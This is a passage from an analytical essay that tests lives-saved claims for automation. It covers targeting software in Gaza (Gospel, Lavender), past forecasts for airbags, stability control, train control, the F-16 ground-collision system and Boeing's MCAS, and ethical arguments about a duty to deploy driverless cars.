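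Kaiser Permanente found no sign of this harm, but it has dedicated nurses to deal with alerts. A hospital that sends every alert to the ward's existing nurses can't assume the same result.

### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

The sociologist Martin Shaw argues in *The New Western Way of War* (2005) that Western governments fight in ways that keep their soldiers safe and leave civilians to bear more of the danger, because they lose support when their soldiers die. During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO aircraft often bombed from high altitude to avoid air defences. NATO lost nobody in combat, while Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 civilians.

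Those figures fit Shaw's argument but don't prove it. Showing that risk moved would require estimating how many civilians would have died if NATO had flown lower or invaded on the ground. A ground war might have killed more civilians.

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers are justified in killing each other because each side threatens the other. On this view, an army that faces no danger loses that justification and begins to resemble a police force, which must establish that a particular person is guilty before using force. Kahn also expects an enemy that cannot reach the soldiers to attack civilians in their home country instead. He bases this prediction on incentives and does not measure the effect.

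The better procedures in Afghanistan suggest that soldiers can be kept safe without putting civilians at greater risk. Arkin's robot would move risk from civilians to the machine, whereas Shaw fears that risk will move from soldiers to civilians. Whether the robot has this effect depends on whether commanders use its expendability to wait longer before attacking or to attack more often.

An army may be tempted to attack more often when each strike requires less money or staff time, or involves less danger. Suppose an army has 100 important targets and 400 minor ones. At first it attacks only the important ones and kills two civilians per strike, or 200 in all. New software halves the deaths per strike and makes the minor targets worth attacking. The army now carries out 500 strikes and kills 500 civilians. An official could truthfully report that the software had cut civilian deaths per strike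 by 50%, even though total civilian deaths had more than doubled.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case in which software may have increased the number of strikes. The Israeli army uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, compared with the 50 or so a year that the army had previously found in Gaza. The army says that the Gospel helps analysts work quickly, that people make the decisions, and that it aims to limit harm to civilians.

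According to army figures that The Guardian reported in December 2023, Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days, or roughly 110 a day. Because the daily number of strikes was about four times as high, deaths per strike would have had to fall by about three-quarters to keep daily deaths the same.

Deaths per target appear to have risen instead. Gaza's health ministry counted about 11,000 deaths in those 35 days, or 0.7 per target. A UN inquiry counted 2,251 Palestinian deaths in 2014, or about 0.4 per target. Both counts include fighters, and both wars involved ground forces as well as air strikes. The comparison also can't isolate the software's effect, because Israel was responding to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and might have bombed far more heavily with any method of finding targets.

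In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that early in the war the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians, and that it often used unguided bombs because it did not consider such targets worth expensive ones.

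The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk, later reported by The Guardian, in which the head of the data science and AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning to find new militants in 2021. But he also said that people made the final decisions.

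The report is credible because the officers' accounts agree, but it is hard to check because the officers are anonymous. Outsiders also have no records showing how long the reviews took, which strikes began with Lavender, or whom analysts would have chosen without it. The claim that Lavender led to more civilian deaths is therefore based on testimony rather than a measured comparison.

If the testimony is right, more accurate identification would have saved few of the civilians at risk. In 100 strikes on supposed junior militants, a 10% error rate would mean that 10 targets were not militants, while a limit of 15 bystanders per strike would permit up to 1,500 other deaths. Perfect identification would have spared the 10, but protecting the bystanders would have required a lower limit or fewer strikes.

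## How earlier safety automation compared with its forecasts

Most forecasts about driverless cars, medical AI and targeting software are too recent to check. Older safety technologies offer a better test, because officials predicted how many lives the technologies would save and people have now used them for years. The later figures for lives saved are also estimates, but most are based on crashes of vehicles that had the equipment.

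### Airbags

In June 1977 Brock Adams, the US Secretary of Transportation, ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints" (airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves). He told senators that these would save at least 9,000 lives a year beyond those already saved by voluntary belt use (*Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary of Transportation*, 1977). His predecessor, William Coleman, had put the figure for airbags at over 12,000, according to *Passive Restraint Systems*, a 1982 study for Congress.

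In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane calculated that frontal airbags saved 2,930 people in 2012, about a third of Adams's figure. Of these, 1,738 were in cars, the only vehicles that Adams's forecast covered, and the rest were in pickups, vans and SUVs.

In *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002) identified the three largest errors in a 1984 version of the government's airbag forecast: it overstated how well airbags work, overstated how many people would die or be injured without them, and understated how many would wear seat belts. The 1977 forecast had the same problems.

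In 1977 NHTSA expected an airbag alone to prevent 40% of deaths. The evidence came mostly from about 10,000 large General Motors cars built between 1974 and 1976. One analysis of severe frontal crashes estimated 4.0 deaths per 1,000 occupants with airbags and 19.4 with no restraint, a fall of 79%. But the researchers had inferred the deaths from injury scores, and some of the people with airbags were also wearing lap belts. NHTSA later studied far more cars and reported in *Special Crash Investigations* that airbags cut drivers' deaths by 31% in purely frontal crashes but by only 11% in all crashes.

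The forecast of total road deaths was also too high. Adams told the senators to expect 66,670 deaths in 1990 if nobody took new safety measures. The actual number was about 44,600. Part of the difference came from safer vehicles and wider belt use, which by Kahane's estimates saved about 8,100 more people in 1990 than in 1977. Adding those 8,100 to the actual deaths gives about 52,700, still about a fifth below the forecast.

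Seat belts made the largest difference. Fewer than 20% of people in new cars wore them in 1977, and Adams doubted that every state would require them. States began passing belt laws in the mid-1980s, and by 2012 belt use had reached 86%. Kahane estimates that belts saved 15,485 lives that year, five times as many as airbags did.

An example from Kahane's paper shows why belts leave fewer lives for airbags to save. Out of 1,000 drivers who would have died in frontal crashes in cars of 1960 design, 879 would still die if the cars had energy-absorbing steering columns. If those 879 had all worn belts, 510 would die, and an airbag that prevents 25.3% of those deaths would save 129 people. If none of them had worn belts, and the airbag prevented the same percentage of deaths, it would save 222.

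The split of lives saved between belts and airbags depends partly on Kahane's method, which credits older equipment first. A driver whom either a belt or an airbag could have saved therefore counts as saved by the belt. Analysts will also have to choose what to credit first when they count lives saved by driverless cars, because human-driven cars are getting safer too.

*Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints* describes work by Graham, Henrion and Morgan, who ranked a compulsory belt law above the passive-restraint rule. They estimated that a belt law combined with airbags would save the most lives.

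### Children killed by airbags

The 1982 study for Congress considered whether an airbag could kill a child who was not properly restrained. It concluded that such dangers were not significant, largely because of the good record of the 10,000 General Motors cars. But that fleet was too small to reveal a rare danger. If airbags killed one child for every 100,000 cars, there would be a 90% chance of no such deaths in a fleet of 10,000.

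By November 1996, passenger airbags had saved 164 people and killed 31 children, according to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 airbag-related deaths, 180 of them children. Most of the children were either unbelted or infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads close to the bag.

The low expectations for belt use contributed to these deaths as well as to the forecast. Federal tests used unbelted dummies, so manufacturers made airbags that inflated hard enough to stop an unbelted adult. In the late 1990s they reduced the force, and safety campaigns persuaded parents to put children in the back seat. The share of parents who said they carried infants in the front seat fell from 16% in 1996 to 1% in 2000. NHTSA confirmed only one airbag death in 2008.

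Airbags have saved far more people than they have killed, but many of the people they killed were children, who were safer without airbags in minor crashes. *Airbag Benefits, Airbag Costs* (2004) estimates that over 8,000 people died in 2003 in seats where an airbag had deployed, but the airbags caused almost none of those deaths.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, which helps the driver stay on the road. In 2006 the IIHS estimated that fitting it to every vehicle could prevent 10,000 deaths a year (CNNMoney, 2006). NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) forecast that it would prevent 5,300 to 9,600 a year.

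NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007) attributes only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives a year to the rule making the system compulsory, because manufacturers already planned to put it in 71% of their 2011 vehicles. Quoting the larger range as the rule's effect would overstate it by a factor of three or four.

NHTSA's forecast of how well electronic stability control would work was close. The agency expected it to prevent 34% of single-vehicle crashes for cars and 59% for SUVs. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) later found 38% fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars and 56% fewer for SUVs, pickups and vans, not counting crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

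Kahane compared a vehicle's last model years without stability control with its first model years with it. To allow for differences in how much people drove the two versions, he used as comparison crashes those fatal crashes in which the system could have made little difference, such as when another vehicle hit the car from behind. For cars, these comparison crashes fell from 1,437 to 986, while crashes that began with a rollover fell from 353 to 98. The ratio of rollovers to comparison crashes dropped by 60%.

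The estimates changed over time. NHTSA estimated in 2011 that the system reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 55% for cars. Kahane thought that some of the 2011 results were based on too little data, and noted that the earliest vehicles with the system were mostly luxury cars and expensive SUVs. The IIHS originally found a 43% lower risk of any fatal crash, but the figure fell to 33% with ten years of data.

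To turn these percentages into lives, statisticians work backwards from the people who died:

lives saved = deaths × effectiveness ÷ (1 − effectiveness)

*Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (NHTSA, 2017) estimates that the system saved 1,949 lives in cars and light trucks in 2015. The estimate for cars starts with the 1,411 people who died that year in single-vehicle crashes of cars with stability control as standard equipment. If the system prevents 37.8% of such deaths, those 1,411 are the remaining 62.2%, so about 2,268 people would have died without it and it saved 857.

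That is well below 5,300, but only about half of the vehicles on the road had the system. About 7,500 more people died in similar crashes of vehicles where it was optional or unavailable. If none of those vehicles had it, fitting it to all of them would have saved roughly 2,800 to 4,200 more people, for a total of 4,800 to 6,200. This estimate leaves out crashes between vehicles, where Kahane found a smaller benefit.

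The result is near the bottom of NHTSA's forecast, partly because deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 29% between 2005 and 2015, leaving fewer to prevent. The full benefit will also take a long time. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016) projects that ESC will not be available on 95% of registered vehicles until 2032, 25 years after the rule.

The newest evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), supports the earlier ones. It used crashes of every severity from 2013 to 2015 and found a 47.7% lower risk of a crash that begins with a rollover. The summary also gives a 51.6% reduction in the odds, but this seems to be a mistake. The model's coefficient implies that the odds with the system are 51.6% of the odds without it, a reduction of 48.4%.

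NHTSA had two advantages in forecasting the benefit of stability control that the airbag forecasters lacked. By 2006, 29% of new vehicles already had the system, so the agency could study real-world crashes involving equipped vehicles before requiring it. Stability control also works without any action by the driver, and no later change in behaviour reduced its benefit as much as belt laws reduced that of airbags.

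### Automatic emergency braking

A car with automatic emergency braking brakes on its own when it is about to hit something ahead. IIHS has found that cars with the technology run into the vehicle in front about half as often as similar cars without it. Yet when NHTSA required the technology in 2024, it forecast that the rule would save only about 360 lives a year, less than 1% of road deaths.

The main reason is that rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal. They make up nearly a third of American crashes but only about 7% of fatal ones, so halving them would prevent at most 3.5% of fatal crashes. NHTSA's figure is lower still because most new cars already had some form of the technology, and the agency counted only what the rule would add. The figure does include pedestrians, whom the rule also requires cars to brake for.

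Nobody can compare the forecast of 360 with actual results until the rule has taken full effect. But the crash data already show how misleading it would be to apply the 50% reduction to all road deaths, which would give about 20,000 lives saved a year.

### Positive train control

Sumwalt (2018), then chairman of the NTSB, explained that positive train control warns a train's driver of, for example, a lower speed limit ahead, and then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. Engineers designed it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and trains entering work zones or running through a switch left in the wrong position.

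The NTSB argued for positive train control (PTC) with a list of past accidents. The first was a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people. By 2019 the list had over 150 accidents, according to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), and CNN (2019) put the toll at 303 deaths and 6,800 injuries. The board wrote in *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) that each preventable death "testifies to the vital importance of implementing PTC now".

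These deaths are easier to judge preventable in hindsight than hospital deaths, because a data recorder can show that a train passed a red signal or took a bend too fast. The total is still small, averaging about 6 deaths and 3 accidents a year over half a century. Most rail deaths happen when trains hit trespassers or vehicles at road crossings. Eno Center for Transportation's *Safer Railroading* (2021) lists eight states that each have more than 80 crossing incidents a year, or over 640 in total.

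When the Federal Railroad Administration issued its rule on positive train control in 2010, it estimated that the costs over 20 years would be about 20 times the safety benefits. The rule went ahead because Congress had required the system in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

Railroads finished installing the system on the required lines at the end of 2020. At the average rate since 1969, the next six years would have had about 18 preventable accidents and 36 deaths. Accidents are a better measure than deaths, because one collision can kill as many people as usually die in several years, and a few years without deaths would prove little. For a fair comparison, investigators would have to judge recent accidents by the same criteria as the old ones.

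Two deadly Amtrak derailments since 2020 had causes that train control does not address. Three people died in Montana in 2021 on track in poor condition, and four died in Missouri in 2022 when a train hit a truck at a crossing. These derailments are not evidence that the system failed, but they show that a list of preventable accidents is a poor guide to the total number of deaths.

### Two systems that take control of aircraft

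Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System can take over when this is about to happen. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map, and pulls the aircraft up at the last instant.

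In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and says the collision-avoidance system can prevent 98% of those deaths. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The Air Force credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

These are probably the most convincing lives-saved figures for any of the technologies here, because investigators can examine each case using flight recordings. Unlike Waymo, the Air Force can identify people its system has saved. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a cockpit display video of one rescue, in which the aircraft recovered by itself after the pilot, a foreign trainee, lost consciousness. He later met members of the test squadron, according to Edwards AFB.

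Some uncertainty remains about the rescues, since a pilot who was awake might have pulled up just in time. The 98% figure is harder to confirm than the individual rescues. Even if no F-16 with the system had hit the ground, 11 successes out of 11 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 76% of the time.

MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, also took control from pilots, with very different results. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to correct this, not to save lives. The software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep.

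Boeing let the MCAS software rely on one sensor at a time and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Replaying earlier 737 crashes could not have predicted these deaths, because older 737s did not have MCAS. To find the danger, Boeing would have had to look for ways the new software might fail and test how real crews would respond. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. The Air Force had looked for failures more directly. Air Combat Command reports that its testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure.

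### What made some forecasts better than others

| Technology | Forecast or expectation | Later result | Main reason for the match or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | at least 9,000 lives a year | 2,930 in 2012; about 290 deaths caused since 1990 | airbags worked less well than expected, and more people wore belts |
| Stability control | 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year with every vehicle equipped | 1,949 in 2015 with about half equipped | NHTSA had data from ordinary crashes |
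| Emergency braking | about 360 lives a year from the rule | about half of rear-end crashes prevented; deaths not yet known | rear-end crashes seldom kill |
| Positive train control | would have prevented about 6 deaths a year | too few expected deaths for a quick test | the system addresses a small share of rail deaths |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 98% of ground-collision deaths prevented | 12 pilots saved | recordings show individual rescues |
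| MCAS | pilots would correct any malfunction | 346 deaths | one faulty sensor could trigger it, and pilots did not respond as Boeing assumed |

These cases are well-known technologies with unusually good records, and MCAS is included because it failed. Because the sample is not random, the table cannot show how often lives-saved claims come true.

Forecasts seem to deserve more trust when they are based on a finished product in ordinary use and the benefit does not depend on people changing their habits. NHTSA did best with stability control, which met both conditions. The airbag forecasters had to extrapolate from a small fleet of large cars and guess how many people would wear belts decades later. A forecast for Waymo's existing service on city streets is closer to the stability control case, while a forecast for every American road in 2050 is closer to the airbag case.

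Thompson and colleagues note that researchers rarely go back to validate the estimates that governments make before issuing a rule. Aiken and Brumbaugh's *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* uses case studies to examine how American officials estimate the safety benefits of transport rules, which is different from checking those estimates afterwards. A 2005 White House budget office review of 47 federal rules compared forecasts with results and found that agencies had overestimated benefits more often than they had underestimated them. The rules were not a random sample, because the office could include only those that somebody had gone back to study.

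## From lives saved to a duty to deploy

Many advocates of driverless cars argue that the cars save lives, that delaying them therefore causes deaths, and that those who cause the delay are responsible for those deaths. A good safety record supports the first claim, but the second also depends on how many more miles the cars would have driven without the delay. Even with an estimate of the deaths caused by delay, the third claim requires a separate argument about who is to blame.

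The Economist's *Unleash the robotaxi revolution* (2025) makes a moderate version of the case. It objects to New York's ban on autonomous vehicles in paid services, a proposal in Boston to require a human safety operator in every car, and a federal limit of 2,500 non-standard cars a year for each company. But it accepts that regulators should require testing and that other companies may struggle to match Waymo's results. Zipper takes its argument to imply that regulators are killing people, though the article does not make that accusation.

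The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin wrote in The New York Times in December 2025 that there was "a public health imperative" to expand robotaxis. He compared the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. The venture capital firm a16z later made the comparison more bluntly, writing that "Human driving is a placebo; self-driving is the drug."

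In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter supporting autonomous vehicles, initially with 18 other clinicians. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), they relied on a study by Waymo employees that found 85% fewer serious crashes over 56.7 million miles. Slotkin told Axios that neither organiser was being paid for the advocacy or had a financial interest in a driverless-car company. The signatories also want every company to report comparable data.

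Waymo's record lacks three features of a drug trial: patients agree to take part, chance decides who gets the drug, and an independent committee usually advises on stopping early. A successful trial supports using the tested drug in similar patients. Waymo's results likewise support deploying more Waymo cars on similar streets, but not other companies' cars or driving in snow.

Suppose a city bans a fleet that would have driven 20 million miles in a year, about the total that Waymo has driven in Austin. As a rough estimate, the ban would lead to about 62 more injury crashes, assuming Waymo's average rates and that every mile would have replaced a human-driven one. It would also lead to about 0.3 more fatal crashes, based on the uncertain estimate that Waymo's cars have 67% fewer fatal crashes than local drivers. If Waymo were short of cars and sent these to another city, much of the benefit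 would move there.

### Accusations of killing

Elon Musk made a much stronger accusation in October 2016. Inverse quotes him telling journalists that if their negative articles "effectively dissuade people from using an autonomous vehicle, you're killing people". But Tesla was then selling Autopilot, which a driver had to supervise, and NHTSA did not publish its flawed comparison of crash rates until three months later. An article about Autopilot's failures might also have saved lives by persuading drivers to watch the road.

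In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen extended the accusation to all AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he called deaths that AI could have prevented if it had not been blocked "a form of murder". His examples, quoted by TechRadar, were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He did not name a system or compare one with current practice, so there is no estimate to check. Automation can also cause friendly fire, as the Patriot system did in Iraq in 2003.

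Waymo holds back new software until it passes the company's own safety checks, so Waymo would also be guilty if delay alone were murder.

### RAND's model of early and late release

Waymo cites *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, to argue against waiting. The study compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

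*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimates each year's deaths with and without driverless cars. Users, not the model, set the inputs, which include how fast the cars spread and improve, whether they increase travel, whether older driverless cars can be upgraded, and how much safer human-driven cars become.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives in most of them in the near term and in all of them in the long term. That means no combination they tried reversed the long-term result, but it doesn't give the probability that early release is better. The article describes two scenarios in detail:

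| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | by 2035 | from the start |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In a simplified version of RAND's model, 37,000 people a year would die without driverless cars, adoption and safety improve in straight lines, and adoption stops at 80% of miles. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives and late release about 400,000, close to RAND's ratio. Only 7% of the lives saved by early release are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early release saves more lives mainly because the cars are already common by the time they become very safe.

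The same simplified model can test two other possibilities:

| Assumption | Lives saved with early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's example | 780,000 | 400,000 |
| Early crashes double the time to reach 80% of miles, from 40 years to 80 | 410,000 | 400,000 |
| Cars become 90% safer by 2025 without wide use, and the strict policy admits them then | 800,000 | 800,000 |

Kalra recognised the danger in the second row, warning that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right policy probably lay between the two extremes. The evidence so far is mixed. General Motors closed Cruise 14 months after its car dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept expanding.

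Kalra and Groves also considered the possibility in the third row, rapid improvement without widespread deployment, and found it implausible. Waymo's record makes it look less implausible, at least for city streets, because its cars learned partly on public roads but reached their low crash rate while driving only a tiny share of American miles. This weakens a suggestion in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save lives, because wider use would help them improve faster.

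RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and says this did not influence the work. A bigger problem is that the model treats each car's safety as known. In Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra admits that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". The formula in her earlier study with Paddock implies that a good chance of showing a 10% reduction in deaths would require about 50 billion miles of driving. At 4 million miles a week, that would take more than two centuries.

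Waymo's reduction in injuries already exceeds the 75% threshold in RAND's stricter policy, but its estimated reduction in deaths does not. The RAND study therefore matters less for Waymo than for a competitor whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers.

### Other ways to save the same lives

The argument from delay usually compares driverless cars with doing nothing. Zipper thinks governments should compare them with other ways to prevent road deaths, such as technology that stops drivers from speeding, restrictions on oversized vehicles, traffic cameras, roundabouts, protected bike lanes, and more buses and trains. Many of these are cheap and quick to introduce.

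He points out that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher charges for cars and stricter enforcement. One year is weak evidence, since a city that averages three such deaths a year would have none by chance in about 5% of years, so the case for lower speeds has to come from longer records.

Waymo replies that society doesn't have to choose between autonomous cars and other safety measures, because Waymo is a private company and its spending does not come out of a city's road budget. It says safer roads would make its own cars safer too. It adds that automatic emergency braking halves only one type of crash, while its cars reduce injury crashes of nearly every type.

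Waymo is right that allowing robotaxis costs a city little, so cheaper alternatives are not a reason to ban them, though they may be a reason not to subsidise them. But Waymo ignores the difference in scale when it compares robotaxis with emergency braking. NHTSA expects its braking rule to save about 360 lives a year once it takes full effect, whereas Waymo's whole record suggests about four fewer fatal crashes.

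Political attention is harder to share than money. Bailey and Erickson (2019) argue in *Selling AI* that promoters' talk of safety has largely silenced discussion of alternatives. Zipper fears that officials will put off unpopular measures, hoping that technology will solve the problem. If they do, the argument from delay applies to that delay too, because postponing a lower speed limit also leads to deaths.

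Some supporters of driverless cars also favor the alternatives. The clinicians' letter, published by Doximity, says that safer infrastructure, speed enforcement and public transport deserve continued investment. RAND's *The Road to Zero* recommends that the country "double down on what works", including laws and enforcement.

A hospital that can afford either an alarm or more nurses should compare the two. Similarly, an army should compare targeting software with better procedures like those that reduced civilian harm in Afghanistan.

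### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Even a machine that saves lives overall may kill some people who would otherwise have lived. Philosophers have long disputed whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to harm people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, and that this is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. James Rachels challenged the distinction in 1975 with two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other comes in planning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men behaved equally badly.

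Even if Rachels is right, his example does not show that a cautious regulator is as bad as a killer. The man who watched wanted the boy to die and could easily have saved him, whereas a regulator who asks for more evidence usually wants fewer deaths and cannot be sure that the cars would reduce them.

But governments license human drivers and build the roads, so they authorise a dangerous activity whichever policy they choose, and regulators can't claim to be merely standing by. Foot also described the driver of a runaway tram who can steer towards five people or towards one, and thought the driver should steer towards the one. A regulator choosing between human and driverless cars is arguably closer to the tram driver than to the surgeon. On that view, the expected number of deaths and the quality of the evidence for it both matter a great deal.

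### Whether people on the street have agreed

Unlike robotaxi passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have not chosen to take part, yet they must share the road with the cars. They did not agree to share it with drunk drivers either, so a lack of individual consent can't be enough to rule out driverless cars. The objection is stronger if the cars increase the danger to people who get none of the benefit.

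Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 gives about 22,600 a year. If nobody else died on the roads, total deaths would still fall by over 40% from about 40,000, but some 15,000 more pedestrians would die each year. So far, though, Waymo's cars have injured fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do.

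People can also consent collectively, through the governments they elect. The clinicians' letter urges states and cities to remove unwarranted barriers themselves. Zipper warns that exaggerated safety claims could help the industry get a federal law that stops states and cities from regulating the cars. Such a law would move the decision further from the people who share the streets with the cars.

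### Whether safer than average is enough

Koopman treats being safer than human drivers as a minimum requirement. He also wants driverless cars to drive as defensively as a competent professional, obey traffic laws, have no unresolved safety defects and avoid shifting risk to any identifiable group. A car that failed any one requirement would be unacceptable, however well it did on the others.

In Koopman's most extreme example, driverless cars cut annual deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school-zone crossing by a speeding car that has run a red light. He is probably right that the public would not accept this. But banning the cars would return annual deaths to 40,000, so it would be better to keep the cars out of school zones while engineers fixed such an obvious fault. His requirements make more sense as grounds for restrictions and repairs than as automatic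 reasons for a ban.

He also doesn't want driverless cars to increase total risk by increasing travel. A reader replied that extra trips have value too, and that society wouldn't accept a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways even though it would reduce crashes. The same objection applies to anyone who claims a duty to deploy the cars because they save lives, since people regularly accept some risk in exchange for other benefits.

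In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin blames slow adoption partly on the illusion that everyone is an above-average driver. Although not everyone can be above average, most drivers can, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate. Suppose nine out of ten drivers have 1 crash per million miles, and the tenth, who often drives drunk, has 11. The average is 2, and a car 10% safer than that has 1.8. If all ten switch to such cars, crashes fall by 10%. If only the nine careful drivers switch, total crashes rise by 36%.

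RAND's list of inputs doesn't include which drivers switch first, so its case for releasing slightly safer cars could be too optimistic. In this example, a car with Waymo's 82% reduction would have 0.36 crashes per million miles, fewer than even the careful drivers have.

State road-safety officials think critics hold driverless cars to an unfair standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, says people have expected the cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" more than 36,000 deaths a year under human drivers. He wants people to judge the cars as they should any other safety technology, by data from millions of miles rather than one viral video.

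He has a point about viral videos, but Koopman explicitly rejects perfection as a requirement, and Zipper does not ask for it. The comparison with older technology supports some of the critics' demands. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but manufacturers still had to make them less dangerous to children. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that the human standard is itself too low and recommends investing in public transport. If 36,000 deaths a year are unacceptable, that is a reason to demand more of human drivers as well as to welcome safer machines.

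Governments also have options between a ban and unrestricted release. In testimony published by RAND (2018), a researcher proposed that regulators allow wider use in stages, as the cars meet stricter safety criteria. This limits the harm from a mistake. If a new driverless car killed twice as many people per mile as human drivers do, it would cause about 0.1 extra deaths over 10 million miles, but nearly 10,000 a year if it did a quarter of all American driving.
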